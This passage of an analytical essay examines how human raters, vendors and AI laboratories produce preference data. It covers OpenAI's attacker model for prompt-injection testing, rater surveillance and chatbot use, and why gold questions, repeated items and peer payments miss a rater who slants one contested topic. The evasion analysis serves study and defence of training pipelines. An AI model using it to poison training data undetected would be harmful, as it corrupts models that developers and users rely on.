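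A slanted criterion is easier to check than an omission because it is written down. If a physician who thinks people shouldn't rely on chatbots adds "urges the user to see a doctor in person" to rubrics about minor complaints, another physician can read the criterion and object. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends writing each criterion so that a grader can apply it without specialist knowledge. This makes grading easier, but it takes an expert to tell whether a criterion belongs in the rubric.

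Researchers can also look for a slant across thousands of rubrics. *Does the Citation Matter?* used keywords to find and remove accuracy and completeness criteria about seeking medical care, which left 247 overviews with no such criteria. Nothing suggests that any physician had slanted them, since advice to see a doctor is often right. But a developer with records of authorship could use a similar search to check whether one physician adds such advice far more often than others. It would be much harder to find criteria that a physician had deliberately left out, such as a warning about a drug's side effects.

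### What automated red-teaming leaves for people

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the model's use against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material such as a web page or email to divert an AI system from its task. During training, GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, while the defending models earned rewards for resisting them and finishing their work.

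OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios it hadn't trained on. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, and the humans in 13%. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, explaining that people can't produce enough attacks, or varied enough ones, for training. Human testers therefore probably supply only a small share of the training examples for this kind of weakness.

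Models now also write some of the tests. For GPT-6 Astra, GPT-Red and other attacker models generated a fixed set of prompts on biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. OpenAI took half of the prompts in each test from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data, so that the model couldn't pass just by learning one attacker's style of prompt.

A human tester who withholds a finding does less harm when an automated system is looking for the same kinds of failures, but people still decide what that system looks for. For each of GPT-Red's training scenarios, OpenAI specified what the attacker could control and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red gets no reward for finding a failure outside that definition, so an omission by the person who writes the scenario could matter more than one by an individual tester.

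SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited in those that use images. Human testers will keep covering these gaps. If only a few specialists work on each gap, one who stays silent could still leave a weakness undiscovered.

Automation also works best when success is easy to define. A program can check whether an agent obeyed a planted instruction in an email, but OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply to a suicidal user was good care.

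## The chain from AI laboratory to labeling vendor to rater

InstructGPT's contractors could ask OpenAI's researchers questions in a shared chat room, but many raters now have no contact with the laboratory whose model they train. The laboratory buys data from a vendor, the vendor's managers run the project, and reviewers check the raters' work. Economists would call each link a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) whose effort and knowledge it can't fully see.

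*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) applies the theory to an AI company and a rater. The company offers a contract, the rater chooses how carefully to work, and the company sees only whether the work passed an unreliable check. Because careless raters don't bear the full consequences of their mistakes, the company ties pay to the result. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which the company can examine only a limited number of answers and pays a bonus if they pass.

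Both models describe raters who want to save effort, so a big enough bonus makes careful work worthwhile for them. The bonus wouldn't deter a careful rater who slants only the comparisons that the guideline leaves open, because that rater would still pass the checks.

### What each party wants and can hide

Both models also leave out the vendor and its managers, who have interests of their own.

| Party | Wants | Knows | Can hide |
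|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Data that improves its model, at a low price | Which model the data will train, and how earlier batches affected it | Its name, its purpose and any plan to stop buying |
| Vendor | To keep the contract and make a profit | Who it hired, and how much work failed review | Unqualified workers and the amount of rejected work |
| Manager or reviewer | Enough acceptable tasks by the deadline | Which raters seem careless or dishonest | Doubts about work already delivered |
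| Rater | Pay, and more tasks | Their own effort and sincere judgment | Guessing, a slant, or help from a chatbot or another person |

Josh Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next*, an investigation published by The Verge and New York Magazine. One was Katya, whose project at the vendor Mercor ended within days of her arrival. People across the industry told Dzieza that an order typically begins when a laboratory finds a weakness in its model. If the model is weak at chemistry, for example, the laboratory asks a vendor for chemists, who produce a batch of data and then wait while the laboratory sees how it affects the model.

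The laboratory may then ask for something slightly different. If the new tasks take longer than the vendor estimated, the vendor cuts pay or tells people to work faster. The laboratory may also cancel the order or go to a competitor. A senior employee of a large data company told Dzieza that the laboratories "want to keep us in the dark", and that the vendor inevitably does the same to its workers.

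Testing each batch on the model gives the laboratory a good check on quality, because a vendor whose data makes the model worse at chemistry may not get another order. But these tests can easily miss slant, since a chemist could make the model needlessly wary of pesticides and still improve its score on a general chemistry test.

### Working for "the client"

Projects in Dzieza's account had code names, and managers referred to the customer only as "the client". Workers who found out who the client was were not allowed to tell anyone, even colleagues. One Mercor agreement let them describe their work only in general terms, such as providing expertise in some field to improve models "for a top AI lab". Some workers were so afraid of breaking these rules that they replaced the code names with their own in public forums, calling a project named Raven "Poe".

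Secrecy about the client weakens a rater's motive to steer a particular model. Suppose a rater wants one company's chatbot to favor rent control, and five laboratories are equally likely to be the client. A slanted label would have a four-in-five chance of going to a different company. The rater also can't tell whether the data will train a popular chatbot, test an experimental model or go unused.

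Raters can often work out who the client is. Watsoo, retelling a Business Insider investigation, reports that many Scale AI contractors found this easy despite the code names, and that some project documents carried a client's logo. Nieman Lab describes a journalist on Scale AI's Outlier platform who rated responses in real, anonymized chats from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT.

The client on Project Lily is also fairly clear. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who work to improve ChatGPT. They read real users' prompts, summarize what each user wants, then rate and critique several possible responses. They can pick a task from a dashboard, but they see the prompt only after clicking on it. This makes it harder to seek out a favorite subject than it was for Anthropic's workers in 2022, who chose their own subjects.

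Secrecy also doesn't deter someone who objects to AI models in general. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that one contractor who had worked for several AI companies admitted to sometimes choosing the worst response to sabotage training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

### Less time and closer monitoring

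Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to said that projects became more demanding while the time allowed and the pay fell. Katya's third project was like her first, except that she also had to find prompts the model couldn't handle. She got no extra time per task and earned $8 an hour less. For another worker, a retail expert, the target time per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half.

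Raters on shorter tasks describe similar pressure. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* quotes a newspaper interview with a woman who rated Google's AI products through GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi. She had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of American data workers based on 160 survey responses and 15 interviews, suggests that such complaints are common. More than half of the workers who received an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained to do.

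AWU-CWA is the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America. A union has an interest in showing that conditions are bad, and dissatisfied workers may have been more willing to respond. However, Dzieza's interviews, which had no union backing, also suggest that conditions are bad. The two groups differ a good deal in pay, so high pay evidently doesn't guarantee enough time. The median in the union's survey was $15 an hour, while one playwright told Dzieza of making $10,000 a month, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour and more for some specialists.

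Time pressure mostly produces careless labels. A rater with ten minutes to judge two long answers may skim them and pick the one that looks more thorough. If many raters do this, the model will learn to write answers that look thorough, even though nobody intended it. Slanting labels deliberately takes more attention, because the rater has to recognize the relevant tasks and choose labels that a reviewer will accept.

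Vendors try to control how hard raters work by monitoring them. Mercor had Katya install monitoring software on her computer before she started. Another Mercor worker, Chris, described a program called Insightful that tracked his time to the second and prompted him to confirm he was working if he stopped typing for a few minutes. The company could deduct time that the software classified as unproductive. Vendors say they need such software to count hours accurately and to stop people from using AI.

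In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries about the monitoring of workers on Scale AI's Outlier platform. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow each worker and that some record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the records could be turned into a video of the whole session. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators have not found any wrongdoing.

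A recording like that could show that a rater chose an answer after two seconds or pasted in text from elsewhere, but not whether the choice was sincere. A rater who read both answers closely and deliberately picked the worse one would appear careful and honest.

Monitoring can also mislead managers about how long honest work takes. Chris was so worried about losing his place that he turned Insightful off while he read instructions, and he kept working unpaid when a task ran over. If enough people do that, a target of three and a half hours will look realistic even if the task takes five.

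### What dismissal costs a rater

Work can disappear without warning. An illustrator named Lindsay told Dzieza about a Mercor project for Meta that paid $21 an hour and ended weeks earlier than expected. Mercor then offered thousands of its workers the same job under another name for $16 an hour. Workers on Surge AI's platform sometimes learn they have lost their jobs when they log in and find no tasks, which they call "the dash of death". In an essay featured by Longreads (2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes that four platforms hired her for seven projects and dropped her from all of them in about three months.

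Mercor told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. It told Fowler that it tries to give "as much notice as possible", but Mercor may not get much notice from its own customers.

In the union's survey, 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and a quarter relied on public assistance. For someone in that position, even a small chance of dismissal could outweigh a strong opinion about how a model should answer, especially if speaking up would change the model only slightly.

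Insecurity can also make dismissal less of a threat. Suppose a rater earns $900 a week on a project that has a 5% chance of ending each week. The project should last another 20 weeks on average, so dismissal would cost the rater about $18,000. If the weekly chance is 50%, the project should last two weeks and the loss is only $1,800. The rater loses much more if the vendor bars them from all its projects, though that future work is also uncertain. Katya applied for dozens of jobs through Mercor and got three.

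Insecure work also gives people little reason to feel loyal to the client. In the union's survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought it would replace their own. One of Dzieza's interviewees recalled an Emmy-winning filmmaker likening the work to "being handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave". Still, the workers in Dzieza's article respond by complaining, working unpaid hours or looking for other jobs. None describes slanting labels, though few would want to admit that to a reporter.

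The way a vendor pays can also influence judgments. The Pulitzer Center reports that workers at the vendor Mindrift are paid only for tasks they complete accurately, and that many wait weeks for a task. If a reviewer decides what counts as accurate, raters have a financial reason to guess the reviewer's opinion rather than give their own. This discourages raters from pushing personal views, but it also spreads the reviewer's mistakes.

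### Raters who use chatbots

When the retail expert's time limit fell to three and a half hours, she turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT for a prompt they couldn't answer. She then had another chatbot check whether the prompt sounded machine-written and make it sound more human. Dzieza reports that all the data companies forbid this because they are selling human expertise.

Three contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox that reviewers may not use AI, and two of them knew of people who had lost their jobs for using it. One said dismissals happened "all the time". Another contractor shared what looked like a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, replied that its contracts ban language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

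Reviewers have to spot offenders largely by eye. An internal document obtained by Cox forbids AI-detection tools as unreliable and tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a person's work, including repeated words, certain punctuation and unusually fast completion. Reviewers must not tell raters why they are suspicious, since that would make cheating easier to hide, but this also makes it hard for an innocent person to answer the charge. Data Workers' Inquiry, which publishes workers' own accounts of the industry, describes Outlier contractors who risk being accused of cheating if they write "too good for a human being".

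Chatbot use can concentrate influence more than a single dishonest rater could. Suppose 40 raters each do the same number of comparisons, and 12 of them let the same chatbot choose between answers. If it chooses the same way for all 12, each rater still appears to supply 2.5% of the comparisons, but the chatbot's choices account for 30%. The effective number of raters falls from 40 to about 9. The 12 would also look unusually reliable when compared with one another, because their choices would match.

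### Spam in an expert program

The best-documented vendor failure was in Scale AI's work for Google. According to Futurism's summary of an investigation by *Inc.*, a program called Bulba Experts was supposed to employ experts in relevant fields. Internal documents covering 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024 describe large amounts of spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT models, and many of the people who submitted it were still paid.

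Scale AI disputes the story. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, as saying that the article had many inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The documents and the reply could both be accurate, since a vendor can receive a lot of spam, pay for some of it and still filter out most of it before delivery. The published evidence shows that bad work entered Scale AI's system, but not how much reached Google or whether any of it changed a model.

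TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes Scale AI spreadsheets, left in publicly accessible Google Docs, that labeled individual contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". A client that saw only the finished data would not have known which workers the vendor considered unreliable.

Gibberish is easier to filter out than a well-written but slanted answer, so a failure to stop spam would suggest that subtler problems could get through too, though it wouldn't show that they did. The spammers apparently wanted quick money, and there is no sign that they cared what the model learned.

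### Accounts with someone else behind them

Sometimes the chain has an extra link that the vendor doesn't know about. Outlier pays according to local wages, so people in poorer countries can earn more by working through an American or European account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in which account owners hire hidden workers and split the pay with them. The workers connect through home internet addresses in the account's country to get past location checks.

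Two reporters joined this market under false names. When they advertised for workers, offering 40% of an account's earnings, one man in Kenya said he was already getting 50% from an owner in Canada. Another claimed to manage a team and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. In a separate test, the reporters paid $100 for an account they never received. Some sellers are therefore swindlers, and the others may be exaggerating.

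When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain who was doing the work, the company did not answer directly. It said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts, deactivating them where necessary. Workers in Europe had noticed Outlier banning more people.

Rented accounts undermine any estimate of influence based on the number of accounts. In a pool of 1,000 equally busy accounts, one person who controlled 40 would supply 4% of the data but look like 40 people supplying 0.1% each. If the vendor sent the same item to three accounts for a majority vote, two of them might belong to that person. However, the people AlgorithmWatch met wanted money. Anyone running dozens of accounts to change a model would also face the fraud checks that blocked the man in Kenya, and would need to do or delegate the work of dozens of people.

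### How far a warning travels

A longer chain adds reviewers, such as those who checked the work on Katya's first project. A single false label has to get past them, but they often work under the same deadlines and vague instructions as the raters. When Chris and his colleagues asked for guidance, a manager might reply with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment".

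A vendor can reject a rater's false labels without telling the laboratory about the rater. Suppose a reviewer notices that a rater always marks down answers critical of one political party. The reviewer rejects that day's work, and the manager removes the rater from the project. The next batch is free of the problem, but the laboratory already has the rater's earlier labels and may never learn that it should recheck them. If a warning has to pass through three people and each passes it on 70% of the time, only about a third of warnings will reach the laboratory.

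Each of those people has a reason to keep quiet. The reviewer is short of time, the manager has a quota to fill, and the vendor would have to admit it sold flawed data. Raters who see a problem may fear for their jobs. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* reports that some of those dismissed blamed their complaints about pay and conditions, while others had heard that the project was winding down. Confidentiality agreements also make it risky to warn outsiders.

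A dismissed rater can also apply to another vendor, possibly one that supplies the same laboratory. Unless vendors share the names of people they remove, the new vendor will see a qualified applicant and not know about the dismissal. A laboratory could guard against this by requiring its vendors to attach a permanent pseudonym to each rater's labels and to report every dismissal for dishonesty. It could then find the dismissed rater's earlier work, including work done through other vendors if they all used the same pseudonym for that rater.

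## Quality control and the chance of being caught

A vendor can dismiss a dishonest rater only after someone notices the dishonesty. Monitoring software records hours and keystrokes, so evidence of a slant has to come mainly from the labels. Developers and vendors can check labels using several kinds of comparison.

| Check | What the developer compares |
|---|---|
| Entry screening | A candidate's test answers with the researchers' answers |
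| Gold questions | A working rater's labels with answers known in advance |
| Several raters per item | One rater's labels with other raters' labels |
| Senior review | A rater's labels with a more experienced person's judgment |
| Repeated items | A rater's label with the same rater's earlier label |
| Reliability estimates | A rater's labels with answers that a statistical model infers from everyone's labels |

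These comparisons can show that a rater is inaccurate, inconsistent or unusual, but an honest rater can be any of those things. None of them involves the rater's sincere opinion, which nobody else can see.

### Screening before the work starts

OpenAI used several criteria to choose InstructGPT's contractors, including a cutoff of 75% agreement with its researchers. It also looked for a score of about 6 out of 7 on the candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts, and asked them which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. The cutoffs were soft, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively from anonymized records.

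A soft cutoff makes sense because a short test is noisy. If the test had 100 comparisons, a candidate whose long-run agreement was 75% could easily score anywhere from 66% to 84%. Screening probably turns away some people who want a very different model, since their answers are likely to differ from the researchers'. But it can't stop a candidate who gives the expected answers on the test and starts slanting labels once hired.

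In 2022, Anthropic spot-checked its workers' writing rather than filtering them on agreement. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. They banned only a few workers, for very poor data.

One of their results partly supports relying on varied judgments instead of filtering them. In the sample where researchers and workers agreed only about 63% of the time, the largest reward model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the workers' did, even though it was trained on workers' labels. Pooling many people's judgments had apparently canceled out some individual errors. But errors cancel only if they point in different directions, and a worker who wrote lively, varied conversations while slanting every choice would have passed the spot-checks.

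### Forty gold questions

Gold questions continue the test during the job. Suppose a rater gets 40 of them, and honest raters miss 25%, roughly how often InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another. An honest rater would miss 10 on average, with a standard deviation (the usual chance variation) of √(40 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 2.7.

Another rater deliberately answers 5% of all items wrongly and judges the rest honestly. On average, this rater misses 2 of the 40 gold questions deliberately and a quarter of the other 38 by mistake, for a total of 11.5. An honest rater would miss 10 on average. The difference of 1.5 is about half a standard deviation, so the developer can't tell it from chance.

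If the developer investigated everyone with 15 or more misses, it would investigate about 5% of honest raters and 15% of raters like this one. In a pool of 40 with one dishonest member, it would question about two innocent people on average and probably overlook the culprit.

Adding questions helps slowly. The expected difference grows in proportion to the number of questions, n, while the standard deviation grows with its square root. The difference reaches two standard deviations when

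0.0375 × n = 2 × √(0.1875 × n)

which gives an n of about 530. Even then, a cutoff that flagged 5% of honest raters would miss more than a third of the dishonest ones. Adding 530 questions might be affordable for a worker who makes 6,500 comparisons, as Anthropic's busiest may have done. An average InstructGPT contractor, though, ranked answers to only about 830 prompts.

Clearer questions help much more. If honest raters missed only 5% of the gold questions, about 85 questions would produce the same separation.

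### Why contested topics go untested

Liu and colleagues recommend gold questions that have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary items. They suggest using a few tens, or up to a hundred, since raters can exploit a system with too few. To find them, the developer uses a reward model to estimate how likely people are to prefer each answer in a pair, then keeps the pairs where the estimate is furthest from 50%. Human experts can then remove any unsuitable pairs. Among the 10% of pairs where one reward model was most confident, its choice matched the human label over 90% of the time on most of the six datasets the researchers tried.

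The researchers tested the idea with 90 people on Prolific, a site that recruits study participants. Some got gold questions chosen in this way, while others got items with an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option". In each group, they compared participants who passed every check with those who failed at least one. The gap in accuracy on the remaining items was larger with the gold questions, which were harder to recognize as checks. So these questions are better for identifying people who do poor work in general, but the experiment didn't include anyone trying to slant a particular topic.

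Selecting gold questions for certainty also excludes the comparisons that a dishonest rater would most want to influence. One vote matters most when other raters are evenly split, and those comparisons have no known answer to test against. If no gold question concerns rent control, someone who votes for every answer favoring it but judges everything else honestly would miss 10 of the 40, like everyone else, and asking 530 or 5,000 such questions wouldn't help catch them.

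Choosing gold questions at random from the whole workload wouldn't solve the problem either. Moral questions make up about 1.1% of InstructGPT's reward-model prompts, so a random set of 40 would have a 64% chance of containing none.

Gold questions are also impractical when the raters are a chatbot's anonymous users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing each user answers from two models, one known to be better, and treating a preference for the better model's answers as a sign that the user rates carefully. This method doesn't require a known answer to each prompt. But a user with a political agenda could still appear careful by preferring the better model's answers on nearly every prompt unrelated to that agenda.

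### Checking by experts and by repetition

Senior reviewers can examine contested items, but they disagree with honest raters too. *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates how many labels a reviewer would need to check to distinguish a rater who is always careful from one who is careful on, say, 80% of items. In its model, a rater considers an item carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin.

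For three of the four public datasets in the study, this took 100 to 500 checked labels per rater, assuming an ideal reviewer who knew what share of people would prefer each answer. The fourth dataset had clearer comparisons and needed far fewer. The researchers consider it infeasible to check a few hundred labels every week for each rater who produces 1,000. A company that could afford so much expert time could have the experts do the labeling, but someone would still have to check their work.

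They propose giving raters some items twice. The chance that a rater's two labels match is

(1 + (1 − δ) × η) / 2

where δ measures how changeable a careful rater's judgment is. If δ is 0.02, a careful rater will contradict themselves on 0.4 of 40 repeated items on average, compared with 4.3 for someone who guesses on a fifth of the items. The difference is easy to see. With δ at 0.2, the averages are 4 and 7.2, which overlap much more. The higher value may be realistic for some tasks, given how erratically people in Ghafouri and colleagues' study scored identical answers.

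Repeating questions to check raters doesn't penalize unusual tastes, since each rater only has to agree with themselves. For the same reason, it can't catch a consistent slant. The researchers' model also leaves out slant, as it includes only careful work and coin tosses.

### Bonuses for passing

The same researchers ask how a company should base pay on such checks. They compare a bonus contract, which pays a fixed extra sum to raters who pass a test, with a linear contract, where pay rises steadily with the share of checked labels that pass. They measure both against the outcome the company could achieve if it could observe the rater's care directly.

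The analysis assumes that raters dislike financial risk, that each further improvement in care takes at least as much effort as the last, and that pay has upper and lower limits. It also assumes that the company knows enough about the rater's preferences to predict how they will respond to a contract. Under these assumptions, the company's loss compared with the benchmark shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a bonus and 1/n with linear pay, where n is the number of checked labels. No other kind of contract can improve on the linear rate. If those rates held exactly, going from 40 checks to 160 would cut the loss by about 57% with a bonus and 75% with linear pay.

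The bonus does worse because raters adapt to the test. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for gold questions. They explain that a rater who is almost certain to pass can reduce effort until passing becomes slightly less likely. As the test gets more precise, the rater can work closer to the passing mark without much risk. Earlier researchers found that the loss shrinks exponentially, but they assumed that raters could choose only among a few fixed levels of effort.

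A rater with an agenda can use the same leeway. Suppose everyone who misses no more than 14 of the 40 gold questions gets a $100 bonus. An honest rater who misses a quarter on average passes about 95% of the time, while one who also deliberately errs on 5% of items passes about 85% of the time and so loses roughly $9 on average. If pay were instead proportional to correct answers, up to $100, the average loss would be $3.75. A committed campaigner might accept either loss to influence a model, and one who slants answers only on topics without gold questions loses nothing.

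### Paying raters for matching their peers

When there is no known answer, a company could compare raters with one another and pay them according to the result. Manyika and colleagues propose this for preference data and set three goals for a payment rule:

- **Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility** concerns arrangements in which raters collect rewards without using any information about the answers.
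- **ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility** is a version of a standard requirement that honesty be a rater's best choice when the others are honest.
- **Effort Competitiveness** concerns the incentive to work hard.

They also introduce a family of rules called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can meet all three goals but have not yet shown to do so.

The simplest rule pays raters a dollar for every match with a randomly chosen colleague, which can make lying more profitable for those in the minority. In a constructed example, 80% of raters prefer a balanced answer about rent control and 20% prefer one that recommends voting yes. People often treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so suppose that a rater who prefers the yes answer expects 35% of colleagues to agree. This rater expects to earn 35 cents on average by voting honestly and 65 cents by voting for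 the balanced answer.

Peer-prediction methods are meant to fix this by rewarding the information in a report rather than simple agreement. One way is to pay more for matching on a rarer answer, for example $5 for a match on yes and $1.25 for a match on balanced. The dissenter, who prefers yes, now expects $1.75 from answering honestly and 81 cents from conforming. A rater who prefers balanced and thinks 84% of colleagues will agree expects $1.05 from answering honestly and about 81 cents from voting yes, so both raters do best by telling the truth.

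*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes two weaknesses of an influential version from 2005, which rewards a report for how well it predicts a colleague's. The method works only if a rater's private judgment helps predict what the colleague will report. Even when honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to deviate, other equilibria can pay at least as well. For instance, raters who all vote for the first answer on the screen can predict one another perfectly without reading anything.

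*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple agreement can work for rankings. Its rule pays raters according to how many pairs of answers they put in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. Honesty is provably best if all the raters see noisy versions of one shared order and have no advance reason to expect any particular answer to rank higher. Honesty then improves a rater's chances of reaching every possible level of pay, not just the average. This matters because traditional methods assume that every extra point is worth the same to a rater, as *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) points out. That assumption fails for a rater who will lose the job below a certain score.

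The assumption of a shared order is plausible when raters judge which of several summaries is clearest. It fails on rent control if supporters and opponents have opposite rankings, or if raters already know which side most of their colleagues are on. Paying raters for agreement could then push them toward the view they expect most colleagues to hold, as in the constructed example.

Even a well-designed peer payment would barely deter a rater who lies on only a few prompts. In the example with higher pay for rarer matches, a rater who preferred the balanced answer but voted yes in order to change the model would lose less than 25 cents per vote. Doing this on nine of 830 prompts would cost about $2 out of around $870 in total earnings.

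*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) deals more directly with people who care about the outcome. It uses charges much like those Sun and colleagues proposed for groups sharing a model. If each person makes enough comparisons, they can gain little by lying, but a developer would have to deduct the charges from raters' wages.

### Giving accurate raters more weight

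A developer can change how much raters' labels count instead of changing their pay. A common statistical method starts by guessing the correct answers from everyone's labels. It then estimates each rater's reliability from how often they gave those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on the reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

Giving more weight to raters who agree with the majority can reward conformity over accuracy. Suppose most raters are right on 80 of 100 chemistry questions and make the same mistakes on the other 20. A chemist who gets all 100 right agrees with the majority 80 times, while a rater who copies the majority agrees 100 times, so the method can give the copier more weight. Hao and Duan (2026) prove in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that common versions of the method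 give raters an incentive to misreport in this way.

Their own scheme needs a later source of truth. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, have each rater report a probability that one answer is better. The developer trains and tests the model, learns which answer customers actually preferred, and updates each rater's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

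The error is the difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if customers preferred that answer and 0 if they didn't. The number α sets the size of the penalty.

Squaring the error penalizes exaggeration. If a rater correctly believes that an answer has a 75% chance of winning, reporting 75% gives an expected squared error of 0.1875, while reporting 100% gives 0.25. With 40 raters and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.18, and a rater who exaggerated like this in every round would end up with about 31% of the expected weight of an honest rater with the same beliefs. This is an advantage over gold questions, which don't detect overstated preferences for the correct answer.

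But the proof assumes that raters want to maximize their total weight, not to get a particular model. A rater with an agenda might gain weight through accurate reports, then use it to sway the results on a few chosen prompts. If each round has 50 prompts, as in the researchers' simulations, getting one completely wrong lowers the rater's weight by at most 0.36% in that round.

The scheme can also create the pivotal rater that a developer should want to avoid, because it is designed to do nearly as well as the single most accurate person. In the 2026 experiments, that person's probability of being chosen started equal to everyone else's and rose to over 90%. If one member had 90% of the weight in a pool, the effective number of raters would be at most 1.2.

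The formal guarantee is weak over realistic periods. The 2024 paper suggests weekly rounds, so 100 rounds would take about two years. With 40 raters, the guarantee then allows an average squared error up to 0.41 above the best rater's. A developer that ignored the raters and recorded 50% for every comparison would have an average squared error of 0.25. The simulations did much better than the guarantee, but the 2024 simulations used randomly generated preferences and outcomes.

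The later paper limits the scheme to questions whose answers can be checked afterward, such as whether sensors show that a road was congested. Hao and Duan note that ordinary crowdwork lacks this kind of verification. Sensors can't verify whether a balanced answer about rent control was better than a "yes".

### What gets past the checks

The table below compares four raters on checks designed to favor the developer. Honest raters miss 5% of the gold questions, contradict themselves on 10% of repeated items, and agree with colleagues 73% of the time. Colleagues are evenly split on the contested topic, which makes up 1.1% of the work and has no gold questions.

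| Rater | Misses on 40 gold questions | Contradictions on 40 repeated items | Agreement with colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and careful | 2 | 4 | 73% |
| Guesses on 20% of items | 5.6 | 7.2 | 68% |
| Deliberately wrong on 5% of items, on any topic | 3.9 | 3.8 | 71% |
| Slants every item on the contested topic | 2 | 4 | 73% |

A rater who guessed on every item would be the easiest to catch, because they would miss about 20 gold questions, and combining the checks would strengthen the case against them. A rater who errs on all topics might attract attention after a few hundred gold questions. A rater who slants one topic looks exactly like an honest colleague. The fifth premise is therefore false for lazy raters and for those who often lie about everything, but true for selective liars unless the developer checks their topic separately.

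Checking each rater on each topic separately creates many false alarms. With 40 raters and 50 topics, there are 2,000 combinations. If the developer flagged every result more than two standard deviations above average, chance alone would produce about 45 flags. Many honest raters also have consistent opinions, so even a pattern that isn't due to chance needn't be dishonest.

A more promising test would use mirrored items, in which only the political side changes. The rater might judge an answer that criticizes a politician from one party and, days later, a nearly identical answer about a politician from the other. An honest rater may judge some pairs inconsistently, but the inconsistencies should favor each side about equally often. If ten pairs differed and all ten favored the same party, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided 1 time in 512. The test wouldn't show whether the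 slant was deliberate or unconscious, but the developer could discard the affected labels either way. It also works only when swapping the sides leaves everything else comparable, which is easier for insults than for economic arguments.

### The cost to honest minorities

Checks based on agreement can remove honest people whose views are unusual. Suppose a fifth of the work concerns cultural or political matters on which 80% of raters take one side, and any two raters agree 73% of the time on everything else. A rater in the majority will agree with a random colleague on about 74% of all items, and a rater in the minority on about 62%. A cutoff of 70% would eventually remove nearly all of the minority. If ten raters in a hundred held such views honestly and one pretended to, the developer would remove ten honest people for each dishonest one.

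The effect on the chatbot may be smaller than the unfairness to the raters. When 80% of the pool favors an answer, training with a small beta makes the chatbot give it nearly every time, with or without the minority's votes. If the split is 55 to 45, both sides agree with colleagues at almost the same rate, so a cutoff can't easily separate them. Losing the minority's votes matters more if the minority knows something the others don't, like the chemist, or if the developer wants to know where people disagree.

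Comparing raters with researchers can do more damage than comparing them with one another. Suppose the public is evenly split on that fifth of the items and the researchers are all on one side. Candidates who share the researchers' views would agree with them on about 78% of the test, and the others on about 58%. A cutoff of 75% would turn an evenly split group of applicants into a one-sided pool. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT included political material among its sensitive texts, but it also asked candidates which groups they could judge for, which may have broadened the pool somewhat.

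Leaving contested items out of the tests would protect honest dissenters, but also anyone who deliberately slants those items. A developer can avoid this trade-off where its guideline settles the answer. If the rule is to make no recommendation on public policy, the balanced answer about rent control can legitimately be the gold answer. Supporters and opponents of rent control can both give it without changing their minds, and a rater who repeatedly fails to do so has broken a rule rather than expressed an unpopular opinion.

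## Deliberate ideological misreporting by individual raters

A rater who slants only one contested topic would probably pass the usual checks, but few people lie at work merely because they could get away with it. The argument's third premise is that some raters want a different model from the one the developer is trying to build, and they must want it enough to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that raters might misreport to amplify certain biases and reinforce narratives that suit their views, but they cite no actual case.

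### What a dishonest rater might want

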